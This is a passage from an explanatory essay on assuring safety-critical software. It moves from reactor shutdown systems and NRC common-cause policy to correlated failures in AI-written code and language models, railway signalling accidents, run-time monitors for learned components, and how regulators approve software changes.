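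Canada's regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had never assessed a shutdown system of this kind. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe what happened when it received the finished software. Ontario Hydro and AECL, the company that had made the Therac-25 and also designed Canada's reactors, had tested the programs extensively but had not written detailed enough requirements. The regulator turned to the computer scientist David Parnas, who proposed the following procedure for each system:

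1. Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote mathematically precise tables of how the system should behave.
2. A team of analysts worked backwards from the code and made a table for each part of the program, showing what outputs it produced from what inputs.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated whether each difference affected the system's behaviour.
4. The companies took the regulator through the results at a meeting that an independent consultant chaired.

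The companies also ran about 10,000 simulated emergencies, and the software ordered a shutdown each time. By the arithmetic used earlier for hours of testing, 10,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that a system fails less than three times in 10,000, which is good but falls short of the one in 10,000 claimed. Confirming that both systems fail together less than once in 100 million demands would take 300 million tests. Butler and Finelli argue more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme reliability.

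The tables provided better evidence about coding mistakes than the tests did, because they covered inputs nobody had tested. They offered less protection against a shared misunderstanding. If the experts had misjudged how the reactor behaves in some accident, they could have written the same mistake into the tables for both systems, and both programs would still have matched their tables.

The regulator granted a provisional licence in 1990. By then the review had caused a costly delay to a station that was otherwise ready to run. The licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software, and Ontario Hydro had to redesign the software within a few years so that engineers could change it safely. For the redesign, the company wrote many separate development procedures for the two systems to keep them different. Knight and Leveson had suggested something similar in 1986, when they pointed out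 that hardware designers search for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them instead of relying on chance.

### A backup without a computer

Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, describes Sizewell B as having a computerised primary system to protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system to back it up for "the less unlikely faults". Welbourne's arithmetic shows why a designer might limit the backup to the more frequent faults. If a fault happens every year, the protection has to be extremely reliable to keep releases below one in a million years. If it happens once in 10,000 years, protection that fails once in 100 demands is enough, and one good system can provide that.

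The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, refused to let the primary system's software operate until Nuclear Electric, the plant's owner, had made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the Inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from prototype to finished product. It also met regulators from the United States, Canada and France over several years to draw on their experience (Hansard, 1992).

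In the main checks Welbourne lists, reviewers examined the documents and the code, traced requirements to their implementation, and confirmed that the program in the machine matched the one the programmers had written. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers another check, static analysis, which examines a program without running it. As at Darlington, much of this work came after the programmers had finished.

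In an open letter to the inspectorate in January 1993, the British Computer Society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, according to Wilkie (1993) in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*. The program was about five times as long as Darlington's two programs together. The society also saw gaps in the evidence that the program met its specification, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's instrumentation manager replied that the reactor's safety case did not need the software to work perfectly. Two months later, the government told Parliament that the inspectorate was already addressing every safety issue in the letter and that Nuclear Electric saw no need for changes (Hansard, 1993).

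Both sides accepted that the software might contain errors, but they disagreed about how much the rest of the plant should do to make up for them. Nuclear Electric's argument was strongest for common plant faults, which the secondary system also covered, and weaker for rare ones, for which the plant relied more heavily on the software. Upgrading the secondary system would have reduced that reliance without anyone having to find any remaining errors.

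France relied on computers for both jobs. Its larger reactors used a computerised protection system called SPIN, with a second, different computer system to help with the more frequent faults. Welbourne understood the claimed failure probabilities to be one in 10,000 for SPIN and one in 100 for the second system, with the two treated as independent. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues accepted that diverse software could help, but rejected claims of extremely high reliability that assumed complete independence between two programs.

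British regulators have continued to favour backups without computers. When they assessed the EPR, the French reactor design chosen for Hinkley Point C, its designers reduced the reliability they claimed for some of its computers, according to the Health and Safety Executive, which then included the nuclear inspectorate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then examined a new non-computerised safety system and how much it differed from the computerised ones. For the UK HPR1000, a later Chinese design, ONR found significant shortfalls in how the main computer platform had been produced, but accepted that the hardware-based backup was different enough.

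### The American rule

The NRC set its policy in 1993, when the commissioners approved a version of a staff proposal, SECY-93-087, in a memorandum, SRM-SECY-93-087. Anyone who wanted to install a digital protection system had to assume that it would suffer a common-cause failure during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or another function that could take its place. Operators also needed control-room displays and manual controls that did not depend on the digital system.

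Under this policy, it made no difference how unlikely or harmless the failure was. In 2022, Dorman asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations, arguing that digital design methods and models of plant risk had matured. The commissioners agreed in May 2023 in NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023). Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, sets out the four points of the revised policy:

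- The applicant must assess the plant's diversity and defence in depth, meaning its successive layers of protection, as thoroughly as the risk warrants.
- It must analyse each possible common-cause failure, using realistic accident calculations, a risk-informed approach or both.
- It must show that it has reasonably prevented or mitigated each failure, or that the failure is not significant to risk. It must provide a diverse backup if a failure is significant and it can't show that other measures are adequate.
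- It must provide independent displays and manual controls in the control room, or propose another approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

Suppose an accident that calls for an automatic action happens once in 100,000 years, and operators or other equipment would cope without that action nine times in ten. Even if the software always failed, the result would be only one disaster in a million years. An applicant could use this calculation, which doesn't require knowing how reliable the software is, to argue that no diverse automatic backup is needed.

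NRC staff have confidence in this approach, called a bounding assessment, but less in estimates of how often digital common-cause failures happen, because there is too little experience to base them on. Dorman wrote that, for equipment with high safety significance, the staff would not approve a calculation that treats such a failure as improbable because of good design. This excludes figures like the 10⁻¹¹ that AECL assigned to the Therac-25's computer.

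The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US industry, also wanted to let applicants use risk calculations for the control-room requirement. The staff disagreed, because without independent controls, operators could not perform critical safety functions by hand if the digital system failed. The staff's draft therefore offered no alternative to these controls within the policy, but the commissioners' final version does.

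### Was the caution worth it?

The case for always requiring a diverse backup is that it works against faults nobody has imagined, whereas a risk calculation includes only the accidents and failures that analysts thought of. A hard-wired reactor trip, like the Therac-25's pulse circuit, can protect people from errors nobody has found. Designers have also wrongly assumed that redundant software would fail independently. Knight and Leveson cite a report that about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe turned out to have common faults.

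The argument against requiring a second system is that it makes every digital upgrade more expensive, so plants keep ageing analogue equipment that wears out and is hard to replace. Dorman accepts that digital technology increases reliability and benefits safety. If so, a rule that delays upgrades also delays those benefits. That loss is easy to overlook because nobody investigates an accident to find out whether a cancelled upgrade would have prevented it.

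Operating records can't establish that protection software is as reliable as claimed, because the software is needed only when something goes wrong. Canada's early reactor computers had a good record, and Welbourne reports 100 plant-years of successful operation for SPIN. But even if each French reactor had needed protection ten times a year, that would be only 1,000 demands. Meeting all of them would show with 95% confidence that SPIN fails less than three times in 1,000, which is not enough to support the claim of one in 10,000.

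The 2023 policy is a reasonable compromise, given how little anyone can measure about software reliability. Bounding assessments let plants omit a backup where doing so would add little risk, without anyone having to guess how reliable the software is. The assessments still depend on the rest of the risk model, including its assumptions about operators. In the example above, the risk would be five times higher if operators and other equipment coped only half the time.

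### Programs written by AI

The cost of writing several programs used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming, but AI has greatly reduced it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification, but this time AI coding agents running models from several companies wrote the programs, in three programming languages.

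| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | About 40 | 131 |

The AI agents' programs failed less often, but they also shared mistakes. Two of the conditions concern the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

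Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful, and on average it was. But more than half of the average of 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and voting is very good at overruling one bad program. It did little to prevent failures from the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times, about as often as many of the faulty programs did alone.

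Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern in a broader test with 12 AI models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages.

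### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

A designer can also train several learned components for the same job and let them vote. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends doing this with models that differ in design or training data.

The largest studies of shared mistakes concern language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. When two models in one set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

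The 60% figure measures how often two models would mislead a voter by agreeing when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Forecasting gives a more direct measure of whether models go wrong on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

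Some of this similarity may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer can mislead every model, much as several students got the 180-degree angle wrong. That doesn't help a designer, because a backup has to work on difficult inputs. Counting suppliers is therefore a poor way to measure diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking that measure against actual failures.

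For cameras on vehicles, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose a way to do this. Suppose a picture shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two networks both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Both networks are right about one object in three, and at least one network is right about two in three. Any voting rule must therefore score between one third and two thirds:

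share that all networks get right ≤ reliability after voting ≤ share that at least one gets right

A developer can calculate both limits from test pictures before choosing a voting rule. The upper limit matters most for safety, because no voting rule can detect a dog that both networks missed. The limits hold only for pictures like those in the test, so a developer whose test pictures include no dogs will not learn that both networks miss them.

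Different networks can also fail together because they receive the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI agents that check one another's conclusions. Using different models doesn't help if they all consult the same corrupted database. Similarly, two good networks connected to one dirty camera both receive the same degraded image.

### Learned components in a reactor's defences

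The joint 2024 paper by the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators leaves the burden of proof for AI with the licensee. The four points of the 2023 American policy don't mention AI, but the policy would presumably apply to a learned component in a protection system, since that component would be digital equipment.

An applicant using one network to back up another would have to document why the same failure is unlikely to affect both. This would be very difficult if both had learned from the same images, because they would in effect share a specification and its omissions. Separate data and developers would strengthen the argument, but the results for language models suggest that an assessor should also ask for measurements.

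A bounding assessment is more promising because it needs no failure rate for the network. The applicant instead has to show that the plant stays safe whatever the network does, whether it fails to act or takes a wrong action, as MCAS did.

The strongest backup for a network is usually a device that does a simpler job in a different way. A driverless vehicle on a nuclear site could use a network to detect people and, as a backup, a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object in its path. The scanner can't tell a person from a crate and will sometimes stop the vehicle unnecessarily, but it doesn't share the network's training data or camera. Such a device is harder to find when the network's task is recognition itself. If a network inspects X-ray images of welds for cracks, no simple sensor can check whether it has missed one, and a second inspection method, such as ultrasound, may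 also need an expert or another network to interpret the results.

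## Stopping as the safe state: railway signalling

A laser scanner can back up the network on a driverless vehicle because the vehicle can stop, and a stationary vehicle rarely hurts anyone. Railway engineers have relied on the same idea since long before computers, designing signalling so that a fault stops trains. A stopped train is the standard example of a fail-safe state, a harmless condition that a system can enter whenever it detects a fault.

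### Wrong-side failures

The track circuit, which detects trains, makes stopping the default without a computer. A battery sends a small current along the rails to a relay, and the signal can show green only while the current holds the relay closed. When a train arrives, its wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and the signal turns red. A flat battery or a broken wire has the same effect. The circuit can't distinguish a fault from a train, but red is the right response to both.

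A wrong-side failure is a fault that leaves trains free to move into danger. ORR, the railway regulator, gives the example of Clapham Junction in London, where 35 people died in December 1988. A loose wire left from rewiring fed current to a relay, so a signal failed to turn red behind a standing train.

A working signal can't stop a train if the driver overlooks it. Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes when a train passes a protected red signal or approaches it too fast. ORR estimates that TPWS removed about 85% of the risk from signals passed at danger on the main line. Full automatic protection of the whole network had been judged too expensive, and a public inquiry recommended TPWS as a stopgap for no more than ten years. It should have been obsolete by 2009 but is still in use.

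TPWS achieved this without being perfectly fail-safe. On trains with older versions, a damaged antenna can disable the protection without warning to the driver. Drivers can also reset the equipment after it stops the train and continue without the signaller's permission, although the latest versions make this less likely.

### Stopped trains can still be in danger

ORR made its estimate in 2025, before two passenger trains collided near Bedford on 19 June 2026. The first had stopped unexpectedly because a fault in its warning system applied the brakes, according to Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026). The second passed two yellow signals and a red one and hit the first at about 49 mph. One driver died and 162 people were injured. The interim report from RAIB, the rail accident investigators, describes missed warnings and unrecognised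 alarms, according to Hutchinson's *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings* (2026). The fault on the first train was not a wrong-side failure, since it stopped the train, but a stopped train is safe only if the trains behind it also stop.

A train may also fail to stop when its brakes are on. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) describes a train in Wales that slid about 1,080 metres past its stopping point in October 2024 and hit another head-on, killing a passenger. The rails were slippery, and neither of the train's two sanding systems dropped sand on them to improve grip. The automatic one probably had an electrical fault, and the driver did not activate the other.

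Stopped trains eventually have to move again, and if the signalling is still out of order, staff direct them with spoken and written instructions, which ORR considers inherently less reliable than working equipment. Engineers therefore want signalling to recover quickly, which computers can do by restarting themselves.

### A restart on the Cambrian line

In October 2017, the Cambrian Coast line in Wales had seven temporary speed limits, all on the approach to level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. Someone who can see 200 metres along the track has 24 seconds to cross before a train at 30 km/h arrives, but nine seconds if the train is travelling at 80 km/h. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) explains how the signalling system lost all seven limits.

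Since 2011 the line had used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System instead of ordinary signals. In this system, a computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. The driver sees both on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces the speed. Signallers entered temporary speed limits at the terminal of another computer system, GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre. Restarting the radio block centre erased its temporary limits but not its permanent ones, and GEST was supposed to send the temporary limits again afterwards.

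1. At some point after 27 September, a database in GEST probably became corrupted. When a standby GEST server took over and read the database, the part of the program that handled temporary limits stopped. The radio block centre still had the limits, so trains continued to receive them.
2. At about 23:10 on 19 October, a train asked for a stretch of track that it had already given up to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as its programmers intended when it met such a conflict.
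3. The restart erased the temporary limits, and GEST did not send them again.
4. The GEST terminal continued to show all seven limits as loaded. The signallers allowed trains to run again at about 23:19.
5. The next morning, three trains used the line and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02, a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported that the information on his screen was wrong.

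No one was hurt. The restart itself was a safe response, because the radio block centre gave no train permission to move until it had finished, but the danger began when the trains set off again.

### The signallers' check

European specifications required the system to control train speeds to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level. GEST met only SIL 2, and its supplier, Ansaldo STS, meant to make up the difference with a human check. After each restart, signallers compared the limits on the GEST terminal with a printed list and clicked a button to let trains run.

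Like a backup channel in a reactor, this check could help only if the display was independent of the part that failed. But on the Cambrian line, one part of the GEST program, the Operation thread, both sent limits to the radio block centre and supplied the display. When the thread stopped, even a careful signaller would have found that the screen matched the list.

GEST had automatic checks, but none monitored its Operation thread. Two other parts of the program tested the links to the terminal and to the radio block centre every half second, and raised no alarm because both links worked. The Operation thread, which sat between those links, sent new data to the terminal only when something changed, so the terminal could not distinguish a stopped thread from a night without changes.

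There were two visible clues. After a normal restart, the flags marking the limits turned green one by one. This time they would have reappeared all at once, but signallers did not have to watch them return. An "unknown exception" message would also have appeared briefly when the thread stopped, but on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and neither the signallers' training nor the manual mentioned it.

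### Documents from a French railway

Ansaldo had recognised in its hazard analysis that the terminal must show the same limits as the radio block centre, but the requirements did not include a separate path through the software for the display. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the code. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know that the signallers' check depended on this separation. The test meant to confirm that the display was correct did not cover a stopped thread.

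Much of the safety case came from a Paris–Strasbourg high-speed line that was then under development and was also going to use GEST. A safety report that Ansaldo wrote and Network Rail countersigned stated that the French version met its safety requirements, but didn't mention that the French design was unfinished.

The French project later changed its radio block centre so that temporary limits survived a restart. It did this because track maintenance staff entered the limits at a terminal far from the signallers, and the designers did not want to involve those staff after every restart. The change happened to remove the weakness that remained on the Cambrian line in Wales. Ansaldo could have made the same change there but thought the signallers' check made it unnecessary.

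### The assessor's question

Network Rail relied partly on an independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, to review the safety case. The assessor had not seen an independent assessment of the French version of GEST and raised this in its most serious category of comment. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no separate safety case because the French railway had not asked for one. Instead, it sent the French railway's review of a document covering the whole signalling system. That review raised five points about GEST, all of which the project had closed.

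Lloyd's Register Rail had asked a good question, but it accepted the review as an answer and closed its comment. The review showed only that someone had examined an unfinished system for a different railway, not that the display in Wales was independent. If the assessor had left the comment open, Network Rail's review panel would have had a clearer warning that the project had departed from the usual process, and might have asked for more evidence.

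Network Rail also had a duty to examine the requirements. It had hired people with experience of similar projects and set up expert groups, but it had not asked those groups or the assessor to examine GEST's detailed requirements critically. RAIB concluded that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to do so itself. Another body checked the installation against European technical standards, but those standards did not cover GEST. As a result, none of the organisations that reviewed the project checked the property on which the signallers' check depended.

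### Memory that survives a restart

At first, staff entered every limit by hand after a restart and sent a test train to confirm the limits. They later replaced this with a second restart and a check against a separate data logger, and confirmed each day that trains were receiving the limits.

The permanent solution, which the French had adopted years earlier, was for the radio block centre to keep temporary speed limits in memory that survives a restart. Network Rail has used the new version since May 2022, and ORR closed the recommendation in March 2024. ORR's letter, Stewart (2024), *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, reports that tests showed the 2017 failure could not recur. But the argument for SIL 4 relied on compliance with software standards and included little testing.

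Compliance alone would be weak reassurance, since the original developers also worked under those standards. The design change is a better reason for confidence, because GEST no longer has to reload the limits after a restart, so a fault in reloading can't remove them. High Speed 1, the line between London and the Channel Tunnel, uses a similar arrangement from the same supplier. According to its operator, cited in Stewart, the trackside computers store the limits and refresh the signallers' display from their own memory. Staff can also set some limits with padlocked switches.

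The new design doesn't protect against every wrong-side failure. RAIB is examining another that occurred in the European train control system near Welshpool, also on the Cambrian lines, on 15 September 2026. That year, Network Rail began using in-cab signalling for services on the East Coast Main Line (Network Rail, *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era*, 2026).

### A missing crossover in Hong Kong

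At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains carrying no passengers collided near Central station in Hong Kong while the rail operator, MTR, was testing new signalling on the Tsuen Wan line. The investigation report by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), *Incident of the New Signalling System Testing on MTR Tsuen Wan Line* (2019), traces the collision to a controller that took over without all the data it needed.

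The system had three computers for each part of the line. The first controlled the trains, and the second kept an exact copy of its data. The third took over if both failed. Most such systems have only two, but MTR wanted a third to meet its strict targets for keeping trains running. The designers had the third computer build some of its data from scratch so that it would not copy a fault from the first two.

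That data included conflict zones, which are places, such as crossovers, where two routes meet and only one train may enter at a time. When the third computer took over, a routine should have combined its stored description of each zone with current information from the track. After a programming change in July 2017, the routine did not run, so the third computer had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central.

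MTR was using 34 trains to rehearse the failure of the first two computers. The third computer took over and allowed one train to enter the station while another was leaving over the same crossover. One driver pressed the emergency stop button too late to prevent a collision. His train was travelling at 19 km/h and the other at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

The design documents listed some of the data that the third computer would not copy but omitted the conflict zones, so the people checking the software had no requirement covering those zones to test against. The contractor had not fully simulated a takeover with two conflicting routes. When investigators did so after the accident, using the same software, the simulated trains also collided. Roderick Smith, one of the experts EMSD consulted, rightly cautioned that a simulation depends on the situations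 imagined by the people who build it, but this one was easy to imagine because the third computer existed to take over from the other two and had to keep trains apart at crossovers.

The project's independent assessor had warned MTR in October 2018, and twice more in early 2019, about weaknesses in how the contractor developed the software. The assessor considered the chance of an unsafe event unacceptably high, but it had been hired to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not for test trains. MTR postponed the opening but continued the rehearsals. EMSD's experts found that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop them. Afterwards, MTR agreed to extend the assessor's work to tests with trains.

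### Restart and switchover code

In both these cases, the restart and switchover code had to restore the information that kept people safe, as well as get the service running again. Such code therefore needs the same integrity level as the function it restores, though engineers can easily regard it as a convenience. If a radio block centre must enforce speed limits to SIL 4, the process that reloads those limits must also meet SIL 4.

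This code rarely runs in normal service. The Cambrian radio block centre was restarting 10 to 12 times a year, which was far too often for a reliable system but gave little evidence of how reliably the restarts worked. Even if 66 restarts over six years, or 11 a year, had all gone well, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that fewer than one restart in 22 goes wrong. Developers have to test restarts and takeovers deliberately, including with corrupted data and with trains in awkward places.

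When a track circuit loses its current, the signal turns red. The Cambrian radio block centre and the Hong Kong controller instead allowed trains to proceed when information was missing. The Cambrian centre had no list of temporary speed limits and operated as if none were in force, while the Hong Kong controller had no conflict zone and operated as if there were no conflict.

Designers can apply the track circuit's rule to software. After a restart, a radio block centre could hold all trains to a low speed until it received a complete list of limits. The correct list is sometimes empty, so GEST would have to send a message even when there were no limits. Without that message, the centre would keep trains slow. This would cause some delay after each restart, which seems small for something that should rarely happen.

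### A missed obstacle raises no alarm

Some city railways already run without drivers, usually on tracks that fences or tunnels keep clear. Elsewhere, a driverless train has to detect people, vehicles and fallen trees. Claij (2026) reports in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners have shown that fully automated trains are technically possible on ordinary track. However, showing that such a train can run is much easier than measuring how often it fails to detect a person.

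Suppose a learned component checks camera images for obstacles. If the camera loses power or the computer stops, a simple timer can detect that no result has arrived and apply the brakes, so stopping works well as a safe state for these faults. But if the component overlooks a person, the hardware is still working and a result of "no obstacle" arrives on time, as it would for an empty track, so nothing detects a fault and the train continues.

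Networks usually give a score with each answer, and a developer can have the train stop whenever the score is low. This catches some mistakes, but a network can give a wrong answer a high score. Another option is to add a second network that rejects unfamiliar images, as the first network in the ADIMA lamp system rejects unfamiliar curves. It may reject an image of fog if the training data had none, but it won't necessarily reject an ordinary-looking image that the main network gets wrong.

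Making the system more cautious also causes unnecessary stops. A network that checks ten images a second examines 360,000 in a ten-hour day. If it wrongly reports an obstacle in one image in 100,000, it stops the train three or four times a day. A developer could require several images in a row to agree, but successive images are nearly identical, so the network may make the same mistake on all of them. Every extra stop leaves a train standing where other drivers may not expect it, and frequent false alarms lead staff to override the equipment, as Therac-25 operators did.

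The train must also detect the obstacle early enough to stop. At 160 km/h, a train that slows by one metre per second every second needs almost a kilometre to stop. A network that reliably recognises people at 300 metres could prevent many collisions at low speed but few at full speed.

### A monitor and a fallback controller

A learned component is easier to supervise when it controls the train's speed than when it looks for obstacles. For speed control, the developer can add a run-time monitor, a simple conventional program that checks the component's commands while the train is running. If a command would make the train unsafe, the monitor switches control to a fallback controller, which does a simpler job in a way engineers understand. The fallback can simply apply the brakes.

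Suppose a network chooses the speed that saves the most energy, and the train must stop before a certain point. The monitor needs four numbers: the speed *v*, the delay *t* before the brakes act, the rate *b* at which they slow the train, and the distance *d* to the stopping point. The train can still stop in time as long as

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *b*) ≤ *d*

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a two-second delay and brakes that slow the train by 0.6 metres per second every second, the left side is 60 + 750 = 810 metres. Whatever the network outputs, the monitor must therefore apply the brakes before the distance falls below 810 metres, with some margin for the time between its checks.

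A separate monitor that can brake the train gives a guarantee that no test of the neural network could. An assessor can examine the monitor with ordinary methods, or a developer can prove that it always brakes in time under the stated assumptions, and neither has to explain the network's weights. British railways already use a similar arrangement without a learned component. According to ORR, some Thameslink trains in central London have driven themselves since 2018 under the supervision of a separate protection system.

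The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. If slippery rails halve the braking rate in the example, the train needs 1,560 metres to stop and runs 750 metres too far. ORR warns that the protection system cannot safely supervise a train's stopping if someone enters too high a figure for the train's braking ability. A cautious figure gives more protection but makes trains brake earlier, so fewer fit on the line.

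The monitor also has to measure the danger without relying on the network. It can do this for speed and distance, but perhaps not for the presence of a person on the track. If its only source is the network's list of obstacles, it will approve commands that endanger anyone the list omits. The Cambrian signallers' check was useless for the same reason. A separate sensor can supply some of the missing information, but the monitor still can't act if that sensor misses the same person.

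### When the system can't stop

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a stopped train, but some of its functions can safely switch off. The redesigned MCAS, for example, switches off when its two sensors disagree, because the aircraft can fly without it. A learned component that is flying the aircraft can be switched off safely only if something else can take over at once.

The fallback controller must therefore be able to fly the aircraft to safety, and the monitor must hand over control while this is still possible. Suppose a learned landing system lets an aircraft descend at ten metres per second. If the fallback needs two seconds to respond and can then slow the descent by two metres per second every second, the same formula shows that it needs 20 + 25 = 45 metres to stop the descent. A monitor that detects the danger but waits until the aircraft is 30 metres above the ground will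 hand over too late to prevent a crash.

The handover can cause an accident. The fallback needs the aircraft's current position, speed and settings, and if it has to reconstruct them, it may omit something, as the third controller did in Hong Kong. Continuously copying them from the learned component avoids this problem but can pass on bad data. Designers can reduce both risks by having the fallback take its own measurements throughout the flight, independently of the component it replaces.

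Developers also need a fallback they can trust to fly the aircraft. If a conventional controller can do the whole job safely, the learned component can add efficiency or comfort while the monitor limits the harm that component can do. The arrangement is harder to justify when the learned component does something no conventional system can, such as landing by camera at an airfield without radio guidance. The fallback might then climb away and fly to an airfield with radio guidance, but only if the aircraft has enough fuel to get there.

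## When a change needs a new approval

A programming change made about 20 months before the trains collided left the third signalling computer in Hong Kong without a conflict zone. After regulators approve a product, its makers keep changing the software to correct faults, add functions or support new equipment. Repeating the whole assessment after every change would leave known faults in use for longer, but if regulators assessed no changes, the product in use would soon have little in common with the one they approved.

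As a compromise, regulators often judge a changed product by how it differs from the approved one. This works only if someone can tell what the change affects, which is hard for conventional software and harder for a retrained model.

### An aircraft from 1967

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as a changed version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an existing type must generally apply the latest design rules to the parts it changes and any areas those changes affect. Older rules can still apply to the rest. The manufacturer can keep an older rule for a changed part if the change is not significant, or if meeting the latest rule would be impractical or add little safety. Only a "substantial" change requires a new certificate.

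The rule has a sensible basis, since unchanged parts have a service record, and a manufacturer that had to recertify everything might put off useful improvements. JATR, the international team that reviewed the certification, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. It also found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of many changes, interactions between systems, or the demands on the crew.

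The angle-of-attack sensors fell into one of these gaps. Boeing had not changed them, and MCAS used their readings without affecting how they worked, so the rule did not direct reviewers to them. Yet a single faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. JATR's members recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change". They wanted manufacturers to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until they show otherwise.

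Cumulative effects are harder to regulate because no single change causes them. The basic layout of the 737's flight computers had changed little in 50 years, and its crew alerting system did not meet every part of the latest rule. JATR found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support newer safety measures. The FAA's guidance on substantial changes focused on large structural changes and did not count changes to software or to the pilots' role. In principle, a manufacturer could replace most of an aircraft's software over several decades without needing a new certificate.

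A retrained component would expose the same weaknesses. Suppose a developer retrains a network that finds runways in camera images. Identifying which part changed helps little, because all the weights may have changed. The retraining does not affect the camera, but the new network may find runways less reliably when the lens is dirty. A reviewer who looked only at the change and what it affects would have no reason to test for this.

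### Substantially equivalent

Under the 510(k) route, the FDA also judges a new device by its difference from an older one. It compares their intended use, technology and test results. The older device may have reached the market this way too, and the chain can go back to devices sold before May 1976. The Therac-25 passed a comparison with older devices although it lacked some of their hardware interlocks.

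Most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised took this route, according to the Congressional Research Service. The route spares makers from proving again what earlier devices have shown, but a long chain of comparisons can allow performance to drift. If the first device finds 90% of tumours and each later one finds two percentage points fewer than the one before it, no single comparison shows a large difference, but the fifth successor finds only 80%.

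Once a device is on sale, its maker must file a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker tests and records other changes without asking the FDA. The maker is also the first to judge which kind of change it has made, so the FDA may never review a change that the maker wrongly considers minor.

In *General Principles of Software Validation*, the FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the maker had introduced the defect by changing software already on sale.

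A regulator who examined only first versions would have missed most of the defects behind these recalls, since only 50 of the recalls came from software as first sold. But a change was not necessarily riskier than a first version, because each product had one first version and could have had many changes. If makers changed each product four times on average, a single change was slightly less likely to lead to a recall than the original release.

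### Changes approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review a change before the maker has made it. Its legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. If the maker later departs from the authorised plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it must make a new submission, and selling the changed device without one is illegal.

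FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results it must achieve.
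- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is a model that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves the images where it detects one up the radiologist's queue. The FDA leaves the performance figures blank, so suppose the original model finds 85% of misplaced tubes and the maker plans to retrain it on new images until it finds 90%. The maker also plans to make it work with more types of X-ray machine.

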